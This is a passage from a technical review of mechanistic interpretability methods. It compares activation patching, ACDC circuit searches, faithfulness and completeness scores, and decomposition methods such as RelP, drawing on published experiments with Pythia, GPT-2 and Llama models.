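Patching can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden would find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and an Italian version would reveal where the model represents the prompt's language.

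Wang and colleagues patched their four steering heads with values from several kinds of counterfactual prompt to find out what the heads convey. The prompts changed the repeated name, its position, or both. The table gives the resulting logit difference between the correct and the wrong name.

| Information about the name's identity | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
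| unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing only the name's identity made the right answer less likely relative to the wrong one, while reversing the position was enough to make the wrong answer more likely. A researcher whose counterfactuals changed only the names would have greatly underestimated the effect of these heads.

Researchers must also choose the replacement value. Wang and colleagues found zeros unreliable, perhaps because later components depend on a certain average input. They used averages when ablating heads, but an average preserves whatever all the texts have in common. Every prompt for the task repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the signal from a head that signals repetition. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023)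 found tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input to make a counterfactual can also push a model outside its normal range, as zeros can.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC using either counterfactual values or zeros as replacements, and compared the results with known circuits. They scored how well ACDC separated each circuit's connections from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

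| Task | Counterfactual values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| later year | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| indirect object | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| share of x's in a list (tiny model) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| reversing a list (tiny model) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Counterfactual values did better on the three language tasks and much worse on the two tiny transformers, which other researchers had built to carry out a known program. Only the tiny transformers have a circuit that is known for certain. The reference circuits for the language tasks came from patching experiments, so part of the agreement on those tasks may come from using similar methods to find both sets of circuits.

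Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, criticise designing counterfactuals for each task and testing components one at a time. Their method mixes random noise into all components at once and learns how much of each component's signal it must preserve to keep the output close to the original. The components with the least noise form the circuit. The method needs no counterfactual prompts, but it still requires a choice of replacement value, in this case noise with the same mean and spread as the component's own activations.

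The threshold and the output measure also affect which components ACDC keeps. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC preserve the logit difference, it missed the heads that work against the right answer, because removing them increases that difference. When they used KL divergence, which measures change in the whole output distribution, ACDC found those heads only at very small thresholds.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

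An automatic search returns one circuit, and researchers often call it "the" circuit for the task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such a circuit is unique by extracting 75 circuits for the same behaviour. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model should then repeat the target. In the counterfactual prompts, random words replace the repeated five words.

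The task was always the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the models' training data, or from a mixture that followed the words' natural frequencies. For each of the five conditions, the researchers ran ACDC three times, with new prompts each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every condition, and the smallest got 30% to 67%.

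At first, the models seemed to have specialised circuits for rare and common words. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models. They also worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rarer ones. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands were right on 92% of prompts with common words, while circuits for common words were right on 72% of prompts with rarer words.

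To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections shared by all five conditions, added the connections specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on prompts from that band and from the others. In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
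|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The added connections helped almost as much on other bands as on their own. The paper describes them as connections found for only one condition, but in every model the gain equals the entire difference between the shared core and a full circuit. The test therefore probably included all of a band's connections outside the core, which makes it weaker evidence about connections unique to one condition. But in every model except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy, so the unique ones can add very little.

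Circuits from the same band also differed widely. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts from the other runs. ACDC removes connections one at a time, and when a model has several routes that would work, small differences between prompts can determine which route remains.

An intervention that didn't use the circuits gave the same result. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one frequency band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, almost as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the models settled on rare words in later layers than on common ones.

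To check whether the method could have missed real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for the table. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

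The evidence is less clear about the small advantage, 0.02 to 0.03 in accuracy, that remains on a circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that patching with counterfactual values causes this advantage, because it disappeared when they patched with zeros instead. But with zeros, the three largest models could hardly do the task. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, but it varied too much to be statistically significant.

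The study also shows that a coarse evaluation can hide these differences. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping all of its components' outgoing connections. If a head has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes one of them, all 100 stay intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections and replaced the rest with counterfactual values. In the largest model, the core shared by all conditions was an incomplete circuit, with an accuracy of about 0.12 under this finer test, but its accuracy was about 0.97 under the coarse one.

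A search based on integrated gradients chose different connections from ACDC, with an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60, but it found no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band either. Its circuits were much less accurate than ACDC's at the same size. In the largest model, they were right on 2% of prompts, compared with 88% for ACDC. The gradient-based search scores each connection separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which may not join up into a working route.

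In a smaller replication, the models had to choose between "is" and "are". Connections again worked across bands, but circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger. Both tasks are simple and all the models are small, so larger models may behave differently on richer tasks. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection for all token positions together, so it could miss specialisation by position.

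Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that two circuits are different mechanisms. Repeating the extraction requires a lot of computation, since their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or roughly ten hours each.

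## What faithfulness means for each kind of method

In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, only about a quarter of the connections appeared in every run of the search, yet each circuit worked about equally well. Whether all of these circuits are faithful depends on what the word means. Researchers use it for at least four different claims:

| Claim | How to test it | Methods that can establish it |
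|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives the same answers as the network (fidelity) | compare the answers on many inputs | rule extraction, substitute networks made of learned features |
| The contributions add up to the value they explain (conservation) | add them up | LRP, RelP, contextual decomposition, integrated gradients |
| The circuit still does the task when everything else is ablated | replace all other values and run the network | ACDC and other searches by patching |
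| The explanation names the mechanism that the network uses | no single test is enough | none of these methods alone |

An explanation can have perfect fidelity, conserve the output or work as a circuit, and still describe a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

### The same answers

The rule "x1 or x2" gives the same answer as the example network on all four inputs, but the network computes that answer by counting the inputs that are on and subtracting 1 if both are. The rule would fit a network with a single threshold unit just as well.

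More demanding comparisons of outputs don't necessarily show which explanation is best. *How far can observation take us* describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute "exclusive or". The experimenters listed every smaller network they could make by deleting neurons and connections, and several of these matched the original on all four inputs. They then added noise to the inputs and tried values far outside the training data, such as (0,10), but still couldn't separate the two best candidates. When they trained the original without noise, one candidate did better on noisy inputs and another on distant ones.

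Substitute networks for language models raise the same problem. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can add to the output of its own MLP block and every later one. Adding error terms and freezing attention and normalisation guarantees that a substitute built from these features matches the original model on one prompt. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that when the features completely replaced the MLP outputs in an 18-layer model, the substitute and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts.

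Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory*, the substitute for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement would be evidence only about behaviour, because the explanation describes the substitute. A partly independent check is to use the substitute to choose an intervention and then carry it out on the original. If the substitute misrepresents the computation, the effects it predicts will tend not to appear. In one such experiment, researchers manipulated transcoder features and the original model answered "Sacramento".

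### Contributions that add up

Conservation rules out very little. On (1,1), even giving x1 everything and x2 nothing would conserve the output.

Two networks can have identical contributions and still behave differently. The example network and a network that averages its inputs, (x1 + x2)/2, both output 0 on (0,0) and 1 on (1,1). Integrated gradients along the path between these points give each input a contribution of 1/2 in both networks. But setting x1 to 0 at (1,1) leaves the example network's output at 1 and lowers the average to 1/2.

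Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for methods whose contributions add up and that are linear, meaning that the contributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the contributions for each. Integrated gradients are one example. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such a method can be no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, though the theorem doesn't show that this always happens. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, because running the model many times may then answer the question better.

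### Circuits that work on their own

To score a circuit, researchers choose a measure of success, m, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and average it over a set of prompts. Arora and colleagues then use two formulas:

faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

completeness = [m(model without the circuit) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

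"Circuit alone" means setting every unit outside the circuit to its average value, and "all ablated" means setting every unit to its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything ablated. A circuit that reaches 4.2 alone has a faithfulness of (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8. If removing the circuit lowers m to 1.4, its completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

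Subtracting the fully ablated model's score prevents a circuit from getting credit for performance that remains without it. If the full model scored 5 and the fully ablated model scored 4, an empty circuit would look 80% faithful without this subtraction.

The formulas average before dividing, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts and the ablated model scores 0, a circuit that scores 6 and 2 has a perfect faithfulness of 1. The scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when components push the output in opposite directions. On input (1,1) of the example network, with zeros as replacement values, h1 alone outputs 2, so its faithfulness is 2. Without h1 the output is −1, so its completeness is −1.

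A faithful circuit can also leave out backup units. On the same input, with x1 and x2 as the units and zeros again as the replacement values, keeping only x1 gives an output of 1, so this one-unit circuit has a faithfulness of 1. But removing x1 and keeping x2 also gives 1, so the circuit's completeness is 1 too, which is as bad as an empty circuit's.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse such cases by classifying a unit's incoming connections by how they combine. In an AND gate the unit needs every incoming signal, in an OR gate it needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each signal adds its own share. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs all the AND and ADDER connections but only one connection from each OR gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore drop the other OR connections,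 which serve as backups.

The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness instead needs every connection into OR and ADDER gates, but only one into each AND gate, since losing any one input turns an AND gate off. Gradient estimates such as attribution patching can miss an OR gate entirely, as they do in the example network when both inputs are 1.

Chen, Yang and colleagues address this by searching twice, once by breaking the behaviour and once by restoring it. AND connections show up only in the breaking search, OR connections only in the restoring search, and ADDER connections in both. If the two searches don't use comparable thresholds, some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR connections. In language models, they found that OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

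Wang and colleagues, who introduced the idea of completeness, originally set a stricter test. They required the circuit and the full model to give similar outputs after any part of the circuit was removed from both. A circuit has far too many possible parts to check them all, and checking only a few can be misleading, so later researchers have often preferred to remove the whole circuit.

### Naming the mechanism

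Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how an explanation can have the right outputs and the wrong mechanism. The model in this example replaces each of its inputs with its absolute value, using two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this model, and on random data it learned almost exactly these units. In a second experiment, 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated input, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and a 0 everywhere else. The transcoder then also learned a feature that was active on that one input and produced the whole answer for it. The original model has no such feature. Transcoder training penalises active features, and the memorised answer needs only one, compared with three for the real mechanism.

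Such a transcoder could give wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs, although its outputs are right on the training data. Its slopes differ from those of the original model. In the original model, each output depends only on its own input, but the memorising feature makes three outputs depend on all three inputs. When Olah trained the transcoder to match the model's slopes as well as its outputs, the feature disappeared. Olah stresses that this result is preliminary. There is also a limit to how far a transcoder can depart from the model, because it replaces one step at a time and has to reproduce the true result of that step.

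Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many mechanisms fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", then tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right. For each circuit, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates so that each gate's value followed from the gates before it. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

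They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for neurons that reacted to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables would. Both algorithms passed, in 159 places altogether, so even this strict causal test did not narrow the choice to one algorithm.

The counts overstate the variety somewhat, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. The researchers acknowledge that many valid explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

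Making a network's connections sparse may not make its circuits faithful either. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights were zero, and extracted small circuits that explained performance on narrow tasks. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations".

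### Five answers for one input

The methods in this report assign different amounts to the inputs of the example network on (1,1), where the output is 1. In the table, "both" is the amount a method assigns to the two inputs together.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Both | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 | each input's share of the sums computed on (1,1), with the bias counted separately |
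| contextual decomposition (Murdoch and colleagues) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | what the chosen inputs add to each neuron, averaged over the rest being present and absent |
| integrated gradients from (0,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | what each input adds as both rise together from 0 to 1 |
| changing one input to 0 | 0 | 0 | – | the drop in output when the other input stays on |
| changing both inputs to 0 | – | – | 1 | the drop in output when neither input stays on |

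Each answer is correct for its own question. LRP assigns the inputs a total of 0 because it assigns the whole output to the bias of h2. Contextual decomposition's answer depends on the rule for handling the bias, and other rules give x1 only 1/6 or 0.

The answers differ because the inputs are redundant. Either input is enough to turn the output on, so removing only one has no effect, while removing both lowers the output by 1. A method's two scores can match the separate effects, 0 and 0, or add up to the joint effect, 1, but not both. The value of 1/2 is an average over the two orders in which the inputs can be turned on. Starting from (0,0), the first input turned on adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each adds 1/2 on average.

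The other reason is that the effects of x1 through h1 and h2 cancel. A method that measures the total effect therefore gives 0, while one that measures each path separately gives two large effects. In this network, the cancellation causes the redundancy, because h2 removes exactly the extra amount that the second input adds to h1.

In a large model, redundancy and cancellation can make the same component look important to one researcher and irrelevant to another.

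### What each side takes for granted

The main argument for decomposition is that it explains the network in a state it actually reached. Every number in the LRP calculation for (1,1) comes from running the network on (1,1), so no artificial state distorts the result. Decomposition also detects backups, since a redundant component still contributes.

But a contribution depends partly on a convention. In the gated neuron from earlier, component B contributed −3, +2 or −0.5 to the same activation, depending on the rule. No measurement of that activation could show which is right. Freezing parts of the model also excludes some effects in advance, such as a neuron's influence on where a head attends.

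If a decomposition's rules conserve the total, its parts will always pass a test of whether they sum to that total. Only predictions based on the decomposition can be wrong, and checking them requires running the network again with something changed. Arora and colleagues choose neurons with RelP but do this kind of check, computing faithfulness and completeness by ablation in the original model.

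Interventions can show that an explanation is wrong. If a researcher believes that a neuron supplies the grammatical number of a sentence, but changing the neuron's activation has no effect on the verb in any context, that is evidence against the belief. The result doesn't depend on a rule for dividing credit among inputs.

Redundancy can hide an intervention's effect, and an intervention may put the network in a state that no input produces, such as the pair (2,0) in the example network. In a larger network, such a state could activate a "dormant pathway", a route to the output that ordinary inputs don't use. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over such interventions. The two sides used different standards of faithfulness. Critics said that the interventions misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that the resulting explanations still allow researchers to predict and control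 the model.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores reliably identify the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size so that neither benefited from keeping more of the model. On 100 prompts, they replaced everything outside each circuit and scored the circuit by the KL divergence between its output distribution and the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For spans of years, they checked only that the circuit's year was later than the start year. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the second set of prompts.

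They began with circuits that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and made variants by swapping some components for others. Because they ran no search, any misranking had to come from the evaluation. On the task with spans of years, the score misranked 4.4% of the pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts. When the replacement values were zeros, it misranked 53.4%, about as many as random guessing would. In those pairs, the circuit with the better score did worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

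They then compared circuits found by automatic methods, including ACDC and edge attribution patching. Across the four tasks in ordinary language models, the score misranked 18.0% of pairs when it used values from other prompts, 27.6% when it used averages and 41.2% when it used zeros. Two other scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, had similar problems.

These rates overstate the problem for the most careful kind of patching, which uses values from other prompts. When the score misranked a pair of circuits there, the circuit it ranked higher was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the search method. With 100 test prompts, many such pairs are nearly tied. The problem is more serious when patching with zeros, because the score sometimes ranks a much worse circuit higher.

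Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to "context distortion". The components in a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. A circuit may therefore score well because the replacements disrupt it less, not because it performs more of the model's computation. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score misranked on both sets of prompts, restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, and recalculated the score. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, gave the better circuit the higher score, on new prompts as well. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

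This is good evidence that a circuit's surroundings affect its score. The figure of 96 is less striking than it looks, because the search could try up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and needed only one to work. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better score.

Their standard for the "better" circuit has limits too. It is based on matching answers, which a circuit can produce by the wrong mechanism. It also requires replacing the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts, so it is subject to the distortion it is supposed to reveal.

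### Tests that almost any network can pass

Some interventions test a claim about an algorithm instead of a circuit. The researcher proposes that a network computes some intermediate variable and looks for where the network stores it. For indirect object identification, the variable could be whether the names occur in the order "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". The researcher runs the model on two sentences, copies the activations thought to hold the variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

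If the variable is stored in particular neurons, copying those neurons is enough. If it is stored as a pattern across many neurons, the researcher must first learn a reversible function, called an alignment map, that separates the variable from everything else. The map converts the neurons' activations into new numbers, the researcher swaps some of these numbers, and the inverse map turns the result back into activations.

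*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that inputs can be numbered in a list, that each layer's activations still identify the input, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order. Because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can look up the input, compute the variable itself, and write back whatever activations produce the predicted answer, so the match comes from the map's computation rather than the network's.

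The hidden layer of the example network doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because (0,1) and (1,0) give the same activations there. Sutter and colleagues argue the assumption is realistic for language models and prove that it almost certainly holds for transformers before training.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. The experiments are more worrying, because Sutter and colleagues trained maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and tested them on new sentences. With a nonlinear map, accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. In the largest model, a map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully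 trained model.

A second task was to decide whether two pairs of items have the same relation (equal or unequal). With linear maps, the relevant variables seemed to become harder to find in the third layer of a small network. With nonlinear maps, this difference between layers disappeared, so the conclusion about where the network stored the variables depended on the kind of map.

Passing an intervention test therefore means little if the researcher has too much freedom to choose what to intervene on. Patching particular neurons, with no learned map, allows the least freedom, and it generally had the lowest accuracy in these experiments. But a stricter test will miss variables that the network stores in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks without an independent theory of how networks store information. Other researchers have taken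 the useful precaution of running the same test on a network with random weights. If that network also passes, the test doesn't show what the trained network learned.

### Proofs over ranges of inputs and replacement values

Most tests of a circuit use a limited set of inputs and one kind of replacement value, so they can miss differences between the circuit and the network on other inputs. In the example network, a circuit consisting of h1, with h2 held at 0, matches the network exactly on (1,0) because h2 is already off. But if each input can vary by 0.1, their sum can reach 1.2, which turns h2 on and makes the outputs differ by up to 0.2.

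In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software to check that a circuit's output never differs from the full network's by more than the researcher allows. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network and feed both the same input. The verifier calculates limits on how far apart the two outputs can be for any input in a given range. To cover replacement values as well, they feed the network a second input and give the units outside the circuit the values they have on that input. A single proof then covers every set of replacement values that the network can produce from a range of inputs.

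Like ACDC, the search removes one unit at a time, but it removes a unit only if the verifier can prove that the outputs stay close enough. Hadad and colleagues applied it to four image networks. The units were single neurons in the digit network and filters in the others, where a filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of the image. The table gives the share of circuits from ordinary searches that were robust over the whole range, and the average time to find a circuit with a proof. For the second-to-last column, the ordinary searches replaced the values of removed units with zeros.

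| Network's task | Units | Robust to input changes | Robust to other replacement values | Time with proof (inputs, replacements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 9.5% | 57.1% | 3 min, 3 min |
| handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 58.0% | 10 min, 12 min |
| traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 38.0% | 17 min, 48 min |
| small photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 46.4% | 50 min, 90 min |

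All the circuits from the new method are robust to input changes by construction, and they aren't much larger than those from the ordinary search. For the digits, they had 15.8 neurons on average, compared with 12.6. But guaranteeing robustness over a wider range of inputs takes more neurons. When Hadad and colleagues let each digit input vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the ordinary circuits was robust, and the proven ones averaged 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is so much of the network that they explain very little.

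The bigger obstacle is scale. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 neurons, as well as attention and normalisation, and the time needed for exact verification can grow exponentially with network size. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Their theory also helps explain why, in ordinary searches, adding a unit to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the example network, with (1,1) as the clean input and (0,1) as the counterfactual, the empty circuit outputs the correct 1. Adding h1 changes the output to 2, and adding h2 as well brings it back to 1. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding units can't make a faithful circuit unfaithful if the proof of faithfulness covers both the inputs and the replacement values, the replacement range includes the input range, and the network can produce any combination of values that its units can take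 separately. Under these conditions, the search ends with a circuit from which no unit or group of units can be removed without losing faithfulness. The example network fails the last condition, because h1 can be 2 and h2 can be 0, but never on the same input.

Even a proof that a circuit is faithful on every possible input shows only that its outputs match the network's. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network combines six units with "exclusive or", and its output always equals x2. One unit copies x2, and this unit alone is a faithful circuit. Another faithful circuit combines two units, one that copies x1 and one that computes "x1 exclusive-or x2", which also gives x2. Neither circuit works if any of its units is removed. The full network contains the units for both circuits, even though they produce x2 in different ways.

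## Measured comparisons between the two kinds of method

Researchers have compared decomposition with intervention by checking how well contributions predict the effects of patches, how much of a known circuit a method finds, and how well a model works when only the parts a method selects keep their own values. All of these tests use interventions as the standard, including the second, because the known circuits were found by patching. The tests can therefore show that a decomposition disagrees with interventions, but not that it has found something interventions miss.

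### Predicting the effect of a patch

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the measured effects of real patches with estimates from RelP and from ordinary attribution patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. The prompts in each pair were identical except that the two names had swapped roles. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

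Across these models, RelP's estimates were closer to the measured effects than those of attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP takes no more compute than attribution patching.

This is strong evidence that RelP can predict the effects of patching whole MLP outputs, but weaker evidence about single neurons. The comparison summed the scores over all the numbers in each output vector, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were exactly twice the true value.

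### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested single neurons. Their four tasks all require a model to choose the right form of a verb:

| Start of the sentence | Right form | Start of the counterfactual | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
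| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and had three steps:

1. On 300 pairs of sentences per task, score every unit and average the scores.
2. Put the highest-scoring units in the circuit. A neuron at two token positions counts as two units.
3. On 40 other pairs, set the remaining units to their average values and measure the circuit's faithfulness and completeness.

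The researchers repeated this for circuits of many sizes. They chose the neurons by decomposition, using RelP, and tested them by ablation in the original model. RelP freezes attention weights and divides credit by convention. Either choice could have led to the wrong neurons, in which case the ablation scores would have been poor.

With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of individual MLP output values. Earlier studies had judged learned features against those output values, which made the network's own units look much worse than they were.

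The distribution of scores helps explain the difference. A few neurons had very high scores, so a small circuit could include most of the total effect. The top-scoring neurons were also spread over many layers, while the top-scoring output numbers came mostly from the last two.

With integrated gradients, circuits made of features learned by sparse autoencoders were still slightly smaller than circuits made of neurons. RelP closed this gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is less than one in 2,000 of the roughly 459,000 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B has at each token position. Finding them took one backward pass per prompt, while integrated gradients took ten. Patching every neuron one at a time would take about 459,000 runs for each position in each prompt.

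The circuit is less complete than one would think from its scores, because the ablations covered only neurons. All the attention heads kept working, so the 200 neurons are enough only together with an attention mechanism that the circuit doesn't describe. CD-T's circuits include attention heads but leave out neurons.

### Fewer pairs, other models and connections

Researchers often don't have a counterfactual for every sentence, so Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment and chose neurons using only the original sentences. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the other units in the comparison, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The ranking was the same when the researchers replaced the removed values with zeros instead of averages.

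This version doesn't use a second sentence, but a researcher must still know which alternative answer to compare, because the score measures the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms.

The hundredfold difference between neurons and output numbers also appeared in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In these models, circuits of neurons were about the same size as circuits of learned features. Sparse autoencoders with four times as many features didn't make the circuits noticeably smaller in the 2-billion-parameter model.

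The results for connections are less encouraging if the goal is a readable diagram. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 top-scoring neurons, which had up to 500,000 connections per example, and removed the weakest connections. RelP's direct contributions worked better than its total contributions or integrated gradients, but faithfulness above 80% still required about 100,000 connections, an average of 100 for each of the original 1,000 neurons.

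The neurons themselves were often easier to interpret. In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences that start like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" were generally in the middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. One responded to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the important neurons were in very late layers and related to the form of that verb.

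### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers a question that takes two reasoning steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had earlier studied this kind of question with a cross-layer transcoder and found groups of features for the separate steps.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups from the Anthropic study, which used a different model and different units.

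Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

A single neuron in layer 23 provided more systematic evidence. Its automatic description was the word "is" in references to state capitals. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, multiplying the neuron's activation by numbers between 0 and 2 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" when the question was about Dallas.

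The result for the six groups is weaker, because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and chose a suitable multiplier for each group. Multiplying an activation by −4 may also put a neuron far outside its normal range. The result shows that changing the groups' activations can steer the answer in the expected direction, but not how much the model normally depends on each group. The ablations in ADAG, which found its groups automatically, test that dependence more directly.

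Arora and colleagues also traced 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found a neuron whose contribution separated sums ending in that digit from other sums, with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A score near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the neuron then contributes less when the digit appears. As a check, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by numbers such as 3 and 7, which shouldn't matter for adding decimal numbers. Those scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance.

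The descriptions of these neurons would not have revealed their role. The neuron for sums ending in 1 had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999, but its description was about the word "and" before lists. So contributions can identify a neuron's role in a task when a summary of its most activating texts doesn't. But these scores only measure contributions, so they don't show that removing the neuron would make the model get the sums wrong.

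In a third case, the model gave the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language of the prompt, and tens tracked either the word's meaning or the scale it belonged to, such as temperature. No single neuron represented "opposite" in general.

### Attention heads and whole MLP blocks

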